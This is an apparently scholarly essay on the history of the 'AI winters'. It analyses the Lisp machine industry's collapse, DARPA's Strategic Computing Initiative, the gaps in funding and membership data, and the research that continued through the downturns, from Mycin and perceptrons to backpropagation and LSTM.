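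The number of programmers set another limit. Harvey Newquist, who edited a newsletter on the industry, estimated in 1988 that customers owned about 7,000 Lisp machines. He thought there might be more machines than experienced Lisp programmers.

Low sales also made it hard for Lisp machine makers to keep up technically. If a new processor costs $20 million to design, a company that sells 2,000 computers has to recover $10,000 from each, while one that sells 200,000 needs only $100. Withington (1991), in a paper written at Symbolics, conceded that Lisp machines always lagged a few generations behind mass-market hardware for this reason. A specialised design can lose to a general one that improves every year, even if it is several times better suited to its task.

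Lisp machine revenue could collapse without an equal fall in AI work, which complicates the usual story of 1987 for forecasters. A customer who bought a $14,000 Sun instead of a $36,000 Lisp machine spent 61 per cent less on hardware while employing the same AI programmer. The makers of Lisp machines suffered a real bust, but some of their lost sales went to cheaper ways of doing the same work.

### The fall of Symbolics

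Symbolics was still expanding in early 1986. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported 880 employees, plans for larger premises, and revenue of $51.6 million for the six months to late December 1985, up 73 per cent from a year earlier. The company signed ten-year leases that year. Its fiscal year began around July, so the fall shown in the following table started in the second half of 1986 or the first half of 1987.

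| Fiscal year | Products | Services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $101.6 million | $12.6 million | $114.2 million |
| 1987 | $82.1 million | $21.6 million | $103.7 million |
| 1988 | $55.6 million | $25.5 million | $81.1 million |

Graylin and colleagues give the product and service figures without a source. The figures are consistent with the newspaper's half-year figure and with Phillips's estimate, since 58 per cent of a $200 million market is $116 million. Product sales fell by 45 per cent in two years, but total revenue fell by only 29 per cent because existing customers kept paying for training, consulting and repairs.

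In the quarter that ended in early October 1987, Symbolics lost $4.5 million on revenue of $24 million. In January 1988 it announced it would lay off about a tenth of its remaining 730 employees, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988). The board had also lost patience with a dispute between Noftsker and the company's president, Brian Sear, over whether to build new high-end machines or sell the software separately, and both men left in 1988. Graylin and colleagues argue that by then many customers wanted the software but couldn't buy it without the expensive computer.

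The Lisp machine business collapsed over several years. LMI filed for bankruptcy in April 1987, Xerox closed its AI spin-off in 1989, and Texas Instruments dropped its Lisp machine in early 1991. By 1991 Symbolics was about a sixth of its peak size and, by Withington's account, the only company still trying to sell Lisp workstations. It filed for bankruptcy on 27 January 1993, according to court papers it later submitted to the Securities and Exchange Commission (Symbolics 1996). It talked to at least fifteen possible buyers and in 1995 sold almost everything it owned for about $535,000, roughly the price of four of its best machines in 1988. Ordinary creditors, who had claimed about $11.7 million, received nothing, and neither did the shareholders.

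Most expert-system companies escaped this fate. Of the thirteen AI companies whose status Phillips lists in 1999, she marks only three as bankrupt: Symbolics, LMI and Palladian, which had sold financial software. Larger companies had absorbed some of the others, and many survivors had moved into customer service or network management. She had picked well-known companies, so her list probably leaves out many smaller failures. It still suggests that software suppliers could drop Lisp and find another market more easily than companies whose whole business depended on a special processor.

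### Japan's Fifth Generation and the programmes it set off

Japan's government, companies and universities planned the Fifth Generation project from 1979 and started it in the early 1980s. They wanted to build, within about ten years, computers that could reason with stored knowledge and communicate in ordinary language. According to one later explanation, Japan had a special reason to want machines that people could talk to, because Western computers handled Japanese writing badly.

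Feigenbaum did more than anyone to make the project famous abroad. In a 1983 book with the writer Pamela McCorduck, he presented it as a threat to American leadership in computing and called for a national effort like the space shuttle programme. He had also co-founded Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, which stood to gain from such an effort and later won contracts under it. This doesn't prove that he was insincere, but officials were taking advice about the size of the threat from someone with a financial interest in their response.

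Several governments and companies responded:

- Britain started the Alvey programme in 1983, with about £350 million from government and industry. It covered expert systems, chip design, software engineering and speech, and revived large-scale support for AI research a decade after the Lighthill report.
- European countries set up ESPRIT, a joint research programme in information technology.
- American companies formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium. It housed Cyc, Doug Lenat's attempt to write down the everyday knowledge that expert systems lacked. Lenat expected the work to take ten years, and in 1989 he thought it needed another five. The consortium dropped it at the end of 1994, and he continued it as a private company.
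- DARPA started the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983.

Alvey and ESPRIT paid for much besides AI, so their budgets are a poor measure of AI spending. The Fifth Generation project missed its main goals. Phillips lists later writers' explanations, including inflated expectations, the difficulty of setting up an unfamiliar kind of research centre, and researchers' lack of enthusiasm. By the late 1980s American officials could see that Japan was no nearer to general machine intelligence than the United States, which removed one of the main arguments for their own programme.

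### What Strategic Computing promised

DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost about $1 billion. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to improve chips, parallel computers and AI software together without committing to particular products. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought officials in Washington would pay only for things they could picture. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, this made Cooper a much better salesman than Kahn. The programme promised the Air Force an electronic assistant for pilots, the Navy battle-management software, and the Army robotic vehicles.

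All three depended on expert systems. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman 2002), the standard history, calls its chapter on AI "The Search for the Generic Expert System". DARPA wanted an engine and a set of tools that every application could share, and it hired IntelliCorp and Teknowledge to develop them. According to *ARPA and SCI*, an online review that quotes the book at length, DARPA wanted systems with 30,000 rules that could apply 12,000 a second, when existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second.

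Faster computers could provide the speed, but people still had to write the rules. Roland and Shiman estimate that Mycin's 475 rules took twenty person-years of work, or about 24 rules per person per year. At that pace, 30,000 rules would take about 1,260 person-years, not counting later corrections. DARPA hoped better tools would shorten the work enormously.

The programme delivered much faster hardware, but the expert systems did not grow with it. By 1992 Hayes-Roth, an expert-systems researcher who had earlier predicted rapid gains in speed, was writing that the field had no theory of how to organise very large rule bases and keep them understandable. The teams working on military applications had to write their own narrower software. Roland and Shiman judge that the two contractors had attempted something nobody yet knew how to do.

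The autonomous land vehicle was meant to drive itself using cameras and a laser scanner, but the computers of the time could process only small, coarse images quickly enough to steer by. It made mistakes when the road or scenery changed slightly, and fixing one ability often damaged another. Cooper's sales method had also made the vehicle a public test of the whole programme. Roland and Shiman title one section of their chapter on the vehicle "The Tyranny of the Demonstration". DARPA gave up the project at the end of 1987, though related work at Carnegie Mellon later proved important.

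### Schwartz's cuts

Jack Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office in November 1987 and stayed until September 1989. He thought the agency should wait for a technology that was already gathering force, as a surfer waits for a wave, and he did not believe AI was the next wave. McCorduck later wrote that Schwartz cut AI "deeply and brutally". He decided to end the IntelliCorp and Teknowledge contracts.

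The sums are harder to establish than the policy. KubeDojo's *The Second AI Winter*, an online teaching text, puts DARPA's spending on expert systems at $3.6 million in 1986, $5.2 million in 1988 and $3 million in 1989–90. These figures are secondhand and need checking against DARPA's accounts. If they are right, spending rose by 44 per cent and then fell by 42 per cent, which would be a large enough fall to count as an investment bust in that one line of research. But $5.2 million was only about a twentieth of the average yearly cost of Strategic Computing, and DARPA's other AI work included vision, speech and language, so the expert-system budget cannot be used as a yearly total for AI.

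When DARPA lost faith in AI, it kept funding computing. Its leaders let the name Strategic Computing fade and promoted "high performance computing", in which thousands of processors work together on scientific calculations. Some of the money and several of the managers moved to the new effort. Steven Squires, who had run the parallel-computer projects, took charge of a new computing office in 1991. Strategic Computing's $1 billion therefore includes a great deal of spending on hardware, and although the programme lasted until 1993, DARPA had retreated from machine intelligence before then.

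People disagree about how much Schwartz mattered. McCorduck portrays him as the man who wrecked the AI programme. *ARPA and SCI* argues that expert systems and robot vehicles failed because the problems were too hard for the methods and computers of the day, whoever was in charge. The budget figures, if correct, suggest that the manager did affect the timing of the collapse, since spending on expert systems had been rising under Schwartz's predecessor, Saul Amarel. Amarel could perhaps have protected that spending for a few more years, but he could hardly have delivered the generic expert system.

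DART, a planning program that came out of Strategic Computing, complicates the verdict that the AI work was a failure. It helped to organise American transport for the Gulf War of 1991, and Victor Reis, then DARPA's director, said it repaid the agency's thirty years of spending on AI within months. Reis was not a neutral judge, and *ARPA and SCI* remarks that such a saving may mostly show how wasteful the earlier planning was. Still, Schwartz had left before DART proved its worth, and any forecast of Strategic Computing's value in 1988 would have missed it.

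### How the private and public declines reinforced each other

DARPA sponsored the AI industry and was also one of its best customers. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) concludes that the growth of AI had depended largely on public money, most of it from DARPA and other parts of the Defense Department. Universities and contractors used grants to buy Lisp machines and shells, so cuts in research funding soon reduced sales. Phillips adds that early government contracts had taught companies to sell impressive technology to experts. The companies struggled to adapt when they had to rely on corporate buyers, who wanted cheap solutions to ordinary problems.

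Companies and the government had each treated the other's spending as evidence that expert systems worked. XCON and a few other commercial successes had helped persuade DARPA's planners that the technology was ready for large-scale use. When companies could not provide the tools they were supposed to, the military projects that depended on those tools fell behind, and officials had another reason to doubt the field.

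The private decline seems to have begun before DARPA's cuts. Symbolics's sales were falling by the first half of 1987, and LMI went bankrupt seven months before Schwartz arrived at DARPA, so his cuts cannot have started the hardware slump, though they may have deepened it. Graylin and colleagues propose an earlier public cause, the end of the "Star Wars" missile-defence programme, whose contractors had bought many Symbolics machines. But that programme continued until 1993, so its end cannot explain lost sales in 1987. A change in what its contractors bought might have contributed, but Graylin and colleagues do not show that one occurred.

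Two important pressures came from outside AI. The Reagan administration's budget cuts reduced what DARPA could attempt, according to Haigh, and a programme behind schedule was an obvious place to save money. Cheaper general-purpose computers would have ruined the Lisp machine makers even in a healthy AI market. These computers should have helped expert-system companies, whose customers no longer needed special hardware. Those companies struggled anyway, which is good evidence that hardware prices were not their main problem.

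### A test of the hype explanation

People often say AI collapsed in the 1980s because its promoters promised too much. Knight, the designer of MIT's Lisp machine, blamed Feigenbaum for predicting that computers could replace doctors within ten years. The explanation is plausible, but too easy to apply after any failure. One way to test it is to look for a technology that started in a similar way and succeeded.

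Haigh suggests relational databases as a comparison. A relational database keeps information in tables, such as one for customers and another for orders, and lets people ask for what they want without telling the computer how to search for it. Many computer scientists at first doubted that this was practical. Researchers at IBM and the University of California, Berkeley, built impressive prototypes, and start-ups with university connections turned the idea into products. The inventors of relational databases won Turing Awards, the highest honour in computer science, as Feigenbaum did. But the database companies prospered, and one of them, Oracle, became one of the most successful businesses in the world.

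Bold claims, academic founders and eager investors are therefore not enough to cause a bust. The most important difference between databases and expert systems seems to be the work the customer had to do after the sale. A company that bought a database already had lists of its customers and orders, and staff with fairly common skills could enter them into tables. Adding new records did not change how the database handled the old ones. A company that bought an expert-system shell had to extract knowledge that its specialists had never written down, and each new rule could change the effect of the old ones. Faster computers let a database handle more records but did little to reduce the labour of writing and correcting rules.

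The comparison is limited because it uses a single pair, which Haigh chose knowing how both stories ended, and because the hype was probably unequal. Nobody warned that Japan would overtake America in databases, and few people expected databases to do a doctor's job. Exaggeration may well explain why so many companies entered the AI market and why so many customers bought systems they had no use for. It would then account for much of the size of the boom, and therefore of the fall, but it does not explain why so few customers found the products worth keeping.

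Some later companies sold similar technology successfully. Phillips describes Trilogy, founded by former students of Stanford's expert-systems group, and i2, whose founder had worked in Texas Instruments' AI laboratory. Both offered software for particular business problems, with much of the knowledge already built in. Customers still needed a great deal of consulting, which both companies made part of their business models.

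## Measuring how deep the winters were and how long they lasted

Symbolics's revenue fell 29 per cent in two years, but one company's accounts cannot show how far AI as a whole declined. Measuring that requires a series, meaning a quantity counted in the same way every year from before the decline until after the recovery. The depth of a winter is the fall from the peak to the lowest later point (the trough), divided by the peak. Its length depends on whether the end is defined as the trough or the year in which the series regains its old peak.

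Suppose yearly funding peaks at $100 million, falls to $60 million three years later, and returns to $100 million nine years after the peak. The winter's depth is 40 per cent. It lasts three years if it ends when funding stops falling, and nine if it ends when funding regains its peak. But if prices rise by 4 per cent a year, the $60 million is worth only $53 million in peak-year prices, so the real depth is 47 per cent. The $100 million in the ninth year is worth $70 million in peak-year prices, so real funding is still 30 per cent below its peak.

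Inflation matters most for the 1970s. American consumer prices rose by about two-thirds between 1974 and 1980, so a laboratory whose grant stayed the same in dollars lost 40 per cent of its purchasing power without any official deciding to cut its funding. Prices rose more slowly in the late 1980s, but adjusting for inflation can still change how a close case is classified. Symbolics's 29 per cent fall becomes about a third in constant dollars, which would count as an investment bust if it happened across the whole field.

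### The gaps in the funding record

No consistent series of AI funding runs from peak to trough in either episode. The best figures are in the National Research Council's history, which reprints estimates of American federal spending on AI research for 1984 to 1988. That spending, including the Strategic Computing Initiative, rose from $105.6 million to $274 million, or about $241 million in 1984 prices, so it more than doubled even after inflation. The figures show very little of what followed the boom, because they stop in 1988 and DARPA had probably planned most of that year's spending before Schwartz took over its computing office in November 1987.

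Whether federal AI funding fell from 1987 to 1988 depends on which part of the budget one counts. DARPA's spending on basic AI research fell from $44 million to $36 million, or 18 per cent. Agencies outside the Defense Department raised theirs from $26.5 million to $35 million, so total federal spending on basic AI research rose very slightly. With applied research and Strategic Computing included, the total grew from $257 million to $274 million.

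The larger total probably overstates AI spending, because it seems to include Strategic Computing's chips and parallel computers. Including Strategic Computing adds between $49 million and $116 million a year, which is about the size of the entire programme. Without it, federal AI funding fell from $165 million in 1987 to $159 million in 1988, a drop of 4 per cent, or between 7 and 8 per cent after inflation.

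Only partial funding figures survive for the years after 1988. DARPA's information sciences budget, which paid for basic AI research, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996, a drop of 37 per cent, or about 45 per cent after inflation. But that budget also covered microelectronics and human-computer interfaces, and some of the basic research money may have moved to a separate applied programme, Intelligent Systems and Software, on which DARPA was spending roughly $60 million a year by 1995.

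The Council gives no total for the 1970s, partly because ARPA often paid for AI inside larger programmes. Project MAC, which developed time-sharing at MIT, spent about a third of its yearly $2.3 million on AI, and a historian who wanted a national total would have to estimate AI's share of every other contract. SCSP (2024), an American technology-policy group, complained that the government still had no standard, timely way of reporting what it spent on AI research.

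### Both episodes in one table

The table below lists the funding figures alongside other measures of the field's size, most of which come from Haigh's two articles in Communications of the ACM. A dash means that none of the works cited gives a figure. Dollar amounts are not adjusted for inflation.

| Measure | 1970s | Late 1980s onwards | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal AI funding, with Strategic Computing | — | $105.6 million (1984) to $274 million (1988) | The 1970s, and every year after 1988 |
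| Federal AI funding, without Strategic Computing | — | $165 million (1987) to $159 million (1988), down 4% | The same years |
| DARPA basic AI research | — | $44 million (1987) to $36 million (1988), down 18% | The same years |
| DARPA information sciences, partly AI | — | $35 million (1991) to $22 million (1996), down 37% | AI's share of the budget |
| SIGART membership | 1,241 (1973) to 3,500 (mid-1978), up 182% | Growth "well into the 1980s", without figures | Peak and trough |
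| AAAI membership | AAAI founded in 1979 | — | The whole series |
| Conference attendance | Nearly 1,000 at the main international conference in 1977 | — | Other years before 2010 |
| Publications | — | More papers submitted to AAAI's 1990 conference, without figures | A count of the field's papers in either period |
| Mentions in books | Steady rise from 1970 to 1980 | Down by more than two-thirds from the late 1980s to 2010 | The trough, since mentions were still falling in 2010 |

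Only book mentions cover both winters. SIGART's membership figures cannot measure the second winter, even if someone recovers the missing years, because AAAI gradually replaced SIGART as the centre of the American AI community. A fall in SIGART's membership might only mean that people had moved to AAAI.

Conference attendance has a different weakness, which is that it counts exhibitors and corporate buyers as well as researchers. Buchanan (2005), in *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI*, remembers that the expert-systems boom increased attendance at the national conferences, whose trade shows earned AAAI a substantial income. If the exhibitors and buyers stayed home after the bust, attendance would have dropped even if every researcher still came.

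The trough of the second winter probably falls in the 22-year gap between the last federal funding figures and the start of the modern attendance data. Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2025) covers thirteen conferences, but only from 2010 to 2024. During the recovery, participation in large AI conferences grew 3.76-fold between 2011 and 2019, according to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Without figures for the 1980s, nobody can say when participation passed its old peak.

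### Haigh's case against a first winter

Accounts of an AI winter in the 1970s rely mainly on cuts to particular projects. Haigh instead looked for evidence about the whole community interested in AI, and he concludes in Communications of the ACM that this community grew throughout the decade.

His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, which roughly doubled in the four years before the Lighthill report and almost tripled in the five years after it. Growth therefore rose slightly, from roughly 19 per cent a year to roughly 23 per cent, in what people usually consider the worst years. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) as a whole grew by less than 50 per cent from 1969 to 1978, and one in eleven of its members ended up in SIGART.

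Haigh also used Google's Ngram Viewer, which shows how often a phrase appears in a large collection of books. Mentions of "artificial intelligence" stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, recovered by 1970 and then rose steadily until 1980. Going by this chart alone, the first winter would have come in the mid-1960s, when ARPA funding was most generous.

Both measures have limits. People could join SIGART without having a research job or a grant. Several books of the period attacked AI's promises, and the Ngram Viewer counts hostile and admiring mentions alike. The comparison with the ACM also makes AI's growth look somewhat better than it was, because computer science was expanding quickly in the universities. American bachelor's degrees in the subject rose from 2,388 in 1970–71 to 15,121 in 1980–81, or about 20 per cent a year, according to figures in Haigh's later article. AI certainly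 did not shrink, and by that standard it roughly kept pace with computer science.

The more serious objection is that neither series would show the kind of cut that ARPA's laboratories complained about. Suppose ten laboratories each had a $2 million contract halved and had to lay off twenty people, all of whom left SIGART. The group gained more than 2,200 members between 1973 and 1978, so its membership would still have more than doubled. A count of people also gives a graduate student the same weight as the head of a large robotics project.

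Haigh largely accepts this. He says any slowdown in DARPA's funding hurt the most visible laboratories most, and that their researchers were the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs. The field's collective memory would then be more negative than most members' experience. This is a good explanation of how histories could describe a winter that doesn't show up in the membership figures.

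The losses may still have mattered. Haigh himself quotes Pamela McCorduck's observation that MIT, Stanford, SRI and Carnegie Mellon still dominated the 1977 international conference, and that other laboratories were scarcer than one might expect given the field's growth. Conferences tend to invite speakers from famous places, so this is imperfect evidence of where the best work was done. But if most of the important research did come from these four institutions, cuts there could have slowed progress even while the number of people interested in AI kept rising.

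Whether those institutions lost much money is less certain than either side's account suggests. According to the National Research Council, DARPA's AI funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford "did not cease or even diminish much", although officials wanted more reports and more tangible results. The Council is describing the period that began when Lawrence Roberts took over the computing office in 1969, and its statement may not hold for Heilmeier's time as director. It also gives no figures and doesn't mention inflation, which could have turned a level budget into a substantial cut in real terms. Robotics clearly did lose funding, which hurt SRI because it had committed heavily to robots.

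Haigh is therefore right about the number of people, and nobody has shown that total funding collapsed. Since an AI winter requires sharp falls in both funding and interest, what happened in the United States in the 1970s doesn't qualify on this evidence. It is better described as severe cuts to certain projects and laboratories. The case for a winter is stronger in Britain, because it went about a decade without a large national programme and Haigh's two series provide little evidence about Britain in particular.

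### How far interest fell after the 1980s

Haigh calls the second episode "the real AI winter". His main measure of it, in Communications of the ACM, is how often books mentioned "artificial intelligence", which fell by more than two-thirds between the late 1980s and 2010. The phrase "expert system" was equally common at the peak and then declined even faster.

Mentions took more than twenty years to fall by two-thirds. If the peak came in 1988, they fell by an average of about 5 per cent a year until 2010, though Haigh's chart shows a steeper drop in the 1990s. Part of any such decline is ordinary change in fashion. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a talk on the history of the name, Haigh points out that most labels in computing have a limited life, and gives "electronic data processing" and "management information systems" as earlier examples. Companies kept processing data after "electronic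 data processing" fell out of use.

Haigh cautions that mentions of AI in books probably understate how well it held up as a subject of teaching and research. The ACM's recommended curriculum of 1968 included AI only as an advanced elective. In 1991, four years after the Lisp machine market began to fail, the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society made AI and robotics one of ten subject areas that every computer science student should cover. They recommended only nine lecture hours, the same as for databases, and universities were free to ignore the recommendation. Still, AI was gaining a permanent place in computer science while its commercial reputation was collapsing. Haigh, who studied at Manchester in the early 1990s, remembers four AI lecturers there, along with postdoctoral researchers and funded doctoral students.

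Research activity also kept growing for at least the first few years. The organisers of AAAI's 1990 conference reported more submissions and needed the conference's largest programme committee to date. Submissions can lag behind funding, since students who started a doctorate in 1986 would be publishing in 1990 even if funding had since fallen. Organisers also have an incentive to describe their field as thriving. But more papers three years into a winter make it unlikely that serious research had stopped.

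The number of American patents in AI, expert systems and neural networks also rose, from fewer than 20 in 1988 to more than 120 in 1996, according to the National Research Council. Some of the increase came from changes in the rules on patenting algorithms, so it is weaker evidence of growth in research than it appears. It still suggests that companies kept building AI into their products after they had stopped talking about it.

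### Evidence from other countries

Nearly all of these figures are American, and the book mentions come from English-language texts. South Korea had a very different experience. Shin (2018), in *Hangul and the "Spring" of Artificial Intelligence Research in South Korea*, describes the late 1980s and early 1990s as a prosperous time for Korean AI, with money from both government and industry. *The Spring of Artificial Intelligence in Its Global Winter*, an article in the IEEE Annals of the History of Computing, likewise dates the founding of the field in Korea to the late 1980s.

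Several researchers returned to South Korea from the United States in 1985 and set up an AI association. Its chairman, Kim Jin-Hyung, knew how American enthusiasm had turned to disappointment, and in 1986 he warned members against exaggerated press reports. The group chose a local problem, getting computers to read handwritten Korean. Many characters in Hangul, the Korean alphabet, look alike, and existing methods could not reliably tell them apart, so some researchers turned to neural networks. In 1994 South Korea hosted the first International Conference on Neural Information Processing, where people from twenty countries presented 300 papers.

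Shin also counted Korean books and articles published between 1981 and 2000. The number of articles generally increased, while the number of books increased less evenly, with some sharp drops. The search terms included "brain" and "neuro" as well as "artificial intelligence", so the counts probably include medical and biological work unrelated to computers. Shin gives no yearly funding totals to compare with these counts.

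Korea was also starting from almost nothing, since it had only begun producing computers in the early 1980s. A country can expand a new field quickly by hiring people trained elsewhere, even while the field shrinks where they trained. *Humans and Machines in the Evolution of AI in Korea*, a 2016 article in AI Magazine, says that AI there had not always flourished as it did by 2016. The Korean case shows that the second winter wasn't worldwide, but Korea was too small to make up for what the United States lost.

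### What the usual dates rest on

The first winter is most often dated from 1974 to 1980. Shin attributes these dates to the historian Colin Garvey, who says that disappointment with general problem-solving ended one boom and a turn to narrower problems began the next. The dates mark a change in research and expectations, and no measure in the table peaks in 1974 and recovers in 1980. Haigh thinks the idea of a winter in those years comes more from online summaries than from scholarly history. Jim Howe of Edinburgh wrote that Britain's winter lasted a decade, four years longer than the usual dates allow, which fits the ten years between the Lighthill report and the Alvey programme.

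Estimates for the second winter vary much more. Garvey dates it from 1987, when the Lisp machine business collapsed, to 1993, when Symbolics filed for bankruptcy and Strategic Computing ended. But both 1993 events are signs of decline, so that year looks more like a possible trough than a recovery. Grosz (2005), in *Whither AI*, recalls "continuing concern" among AI researchers in 1993–95 about a winter.

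Some popular accounts extend the winter to 2000, though none of the measures in the table turns upward in that year. Haigh's "two-decade slump" is consistent with the data on book mentions, which were still falling in 2010, before deep learning made the name fashionable again. Two decades is a sound estimate of how long AI was out of favour as a topic, but not of how long funding was reduced or research stalled.

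Turing Awards are a poor guide to conditions in AI when they were given, because committees often reward work many years after it was done. Newell and Simon shared the award for 1975, and no AI researcher won again until Feigenbaum and Raj Reddy in 1994. By that measure, the first winter would have lasted through the entire expert-systems boom and ended after the commercial industry had collapsed.

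DARPA's information sciences budget is the most useful funding evidence for how long the second winter lasted, and it suggests that the winter ended later than 1993. In 1996, the budget was well below its 1991 level. If AI's share of it stayed about the same, DARPA, the field's main sponsor, was still spending less on basic AI research than in 1991, nine years after the Lisp machine market began to fail.

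## Finding out which research continued

Falling budgets don't show how much AI researchers achieved during the winters. Several methods behind current systems date from years when the field was out of favour, but that alone doesn't show that funding cuts do little harm. The harm also depends on what researchers kept working on, who paid them, and what they gave up.

### Research in the 1970s

According to the National Research Council, Feigenbaum's group at Stanford worked on Mycin, its medical program, from 1972 to 1980, nearly the same years as the supposed first winter. The group had started its earlier program, DENDRAL, with a grant from NASA, and American health agencies paid for much of Mycin. In a test published in 1979, eight specialists judged treatments for ten meningitis patients without knowing who had proposed them. They found 65 per cent of Mycin's recommendations acceptable,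 against 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for five members of Stanford's medical faculty. Hospitals never adopted Mycin for routine care, but the program with its medical knowledge removed became a model for the expert-system products of the 1980s.

Researchers also studied how to represent knowledge in a computer. In 1974 Marvin Minsky, whose MIT laboratory had ARPA support, proposed using frames. A frame holds the usual facts about a type of thing, and frames for narrower types inherit those facts. A frame for birds might include wings and flight, and a frame for penguins would inherit the wings but override the flight. Frames strongly influenced object-oriented programming, now a standard way to organise large programs.

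Alain Colmerauer and Philippe Roussel created Prolog in Marseille in 1972 with French government money, because they wanted computers to converse in French. Robert Kowalski, from Bernard Meltzer's group at Edinburgh, supplied much of the theory. A Prolog programmer writes facts and rules as logical statements, and the computer searches for a proof of whatever the user asks. Japan later based its Fifth Generation project on this style of programming.

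### *Perceptrons* and the decline of neural networks

Neural network research had a much worse decade. Frank Rosenblatt of Cornell had designed the best-known early neural network, the Mark I Perceptron, in the late 1950s with US military funding. Haigh's *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a 400-pixel camera feeding a layer of 512 adjustable weights, which drove eight outputs.

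A unit in such a machine multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed what a single layer of weights cannot do. The simplest example is exclusive-or, where the unit should answer yes if exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold θ. The unit then has to satisfy four conditions:

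- Neither input on, answer no: 0 ≤ θ
- Only the first input on, answer yes: w₁ > θ
- Only the second input on, answer yes: w₂ > θ
- Both inputs on, answer no: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

If each weight is greater than θ, their sum is greater than 2θ, which is at least θ because θ is not negative. But the last condition requires the sum to be no greater than θ, so no choice of weights works.

Researchers already knew that a network with another layer of units between input and output can compute exclusive-or, but they had no efficient way to train the extra layer. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement" that extending perceptrons to many layers would be sterile, and they called this an important research question.

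People often say that this book ended research on neural networks. Papert retold the story as an ironic fairy tale in *One AI or Many?* on The Daily Papert. In the tale, two sisters compete for "Lord DARPA's" money, and Minsky and Papert are the huntsmen sent to kill one of them.

Olazaran's interviews with researchers and officials from the period, in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), suggest that neural-network research was already declining before Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969. The neural-network group at SRI ran out of money in 1966 and moved into robotics. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had trouble with its machines in the mid-1960s and turned to antennas and telephone systems. Rosenblatt carried on, but his main sponsor, Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money "well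 before" the book appeared. Denicoff's office could offer $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could spend millions and had chosen symbolic AI.

The officials gave other reasons for Rosenblatt's difficulties. He was not promising large practical benefits, and one official doubted that the electronics of the time could support the machines he wanted. Growth in American science funding had also slowed from about 1965. Rosenblatt, the field's leading advocate, died in a boating accident in 1971, two years after *Perceptrons* came out.

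The dates do not rule out the book's arguments as a cause, because many of them were already well known by the mid-1960s and could have put off sponsors before publication. Minsky claimed in 1981 that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons and that the book "put a stop to those". Stephen Grossberg, who worked on neural networks throughout the 1970s, recalled hostility from Minsky and Papert while he was a professor at MIT.

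Olazaran argues in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996) that people came to believe *Perceptrons* had disproved the whole approach as symbolic AI became established and sought legitimacy. This is a persuasive account of the book's reputation. But he also argues that the critics' case was not inherently better than Rosenblatt's, which gives too little weight to the fact that nobody could train multilayer networks well. That gave sponsors a good reason to hesitate. The book probably deepened and prolonged a decline that had begun several years earlier.

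A small community survived by moving towards neuroscience and psychology. It was relatively stronger in Europe than in the United States, and its European members included Teuvo Kohonen and David Willshaw, who studied memory. In Japan, Kunihiko Fukushima worked at the laboratories of the public broadcaster NHK. In 1980 he published the Neocognitron, a network that could recognise a pattern even when the pattern shifted position.

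### Research after 1986

David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized a solution to the training problem in 1986. The method, backpropagation, runs an example through the network and measures the error in the answer. It works backwards, layer by layer, to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. The Office of Naval Research, which had earlier sponsored Rosenblatt, helped pay for the work.

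In 1989 Yann LeCun, at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, applied backpropagation to a design similar to Fukushima's. This design, a convolutional network, uses the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so it has far fewer weights to learn than a network that treats each position separately. The US Postal Service supplied the images, according to Law's *Bell Labs and the 'neural' network, 1986–1996*. An earlier network from the same department, in 1988, had misread 6 per cent of handwritten digits, while the researchers estimated that people misread 2.5 per cent. Commercial cheque-reading machines began using the technology in 1996.

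In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published long short-term memory (LSTM), which improved networks that process sequences, such as speech. Germany's public research foundation supported the work. When backpropagation traces an error back through a sequence, it multiplies the correction by some factor at every step. With a factor of 0.9, about 0.00003 of the correction remains after 100 steps, so the network hardly learns from anything that far back. LSTM adds a memory cell that passes the correction back with a factor of one. Google used LSTM in speech recognition and translation almost twenty years later.

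Hinton had meanwhile moved to Toronto, partly because he objected to American computer scientists' involvement in "Star Wars". In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, now called CIFAR, started a small programme, led by Hinton, that regularly brought together LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and other neural-network researchers. In 2012 Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with AlexNet, a convolutional network running on graphics chips. That result set off the investment boom in deep learning.

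Other researchers based their AI work on probability. With partial support from the National Science Foundation, Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, developed Bayesian networks, which record only the direct influences between uncertain facts. A full table of probabilities for 20 yes-or-no facts needs 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, numbers. If no fact depends directly on more than three others, a Bayesian network needs at most 20 × 2³, or 160. Microsoft used such networks to guess when people needed help with Office 97.

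IBM had begun applying statistics to speech in the 1970s, under Fred Jelinek. His group's system chose the words that made this product largest:

P(sounds, given the words) × P(words)

The group estimated the probabilities from data instead of asking linguists for rules. Its largest text source was 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while fighting antitrust cases. By 1984 the system had a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe took all night to process a sentence.

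DARPA returned to speech research in 1984 as part of Strategic Computing. To avoid another dispute like the one over Harpy, its managers agreed with researchers in advance on how systems would be scored. Each year, competing groups ran their systems on the same test material, and a government standards agency helped set the rules. According to the National Research Council, groups quickly adopted whatever worked best, and laboratories in Britain and France joined in. Critics thought the tests narrowed the range of methods people tried.

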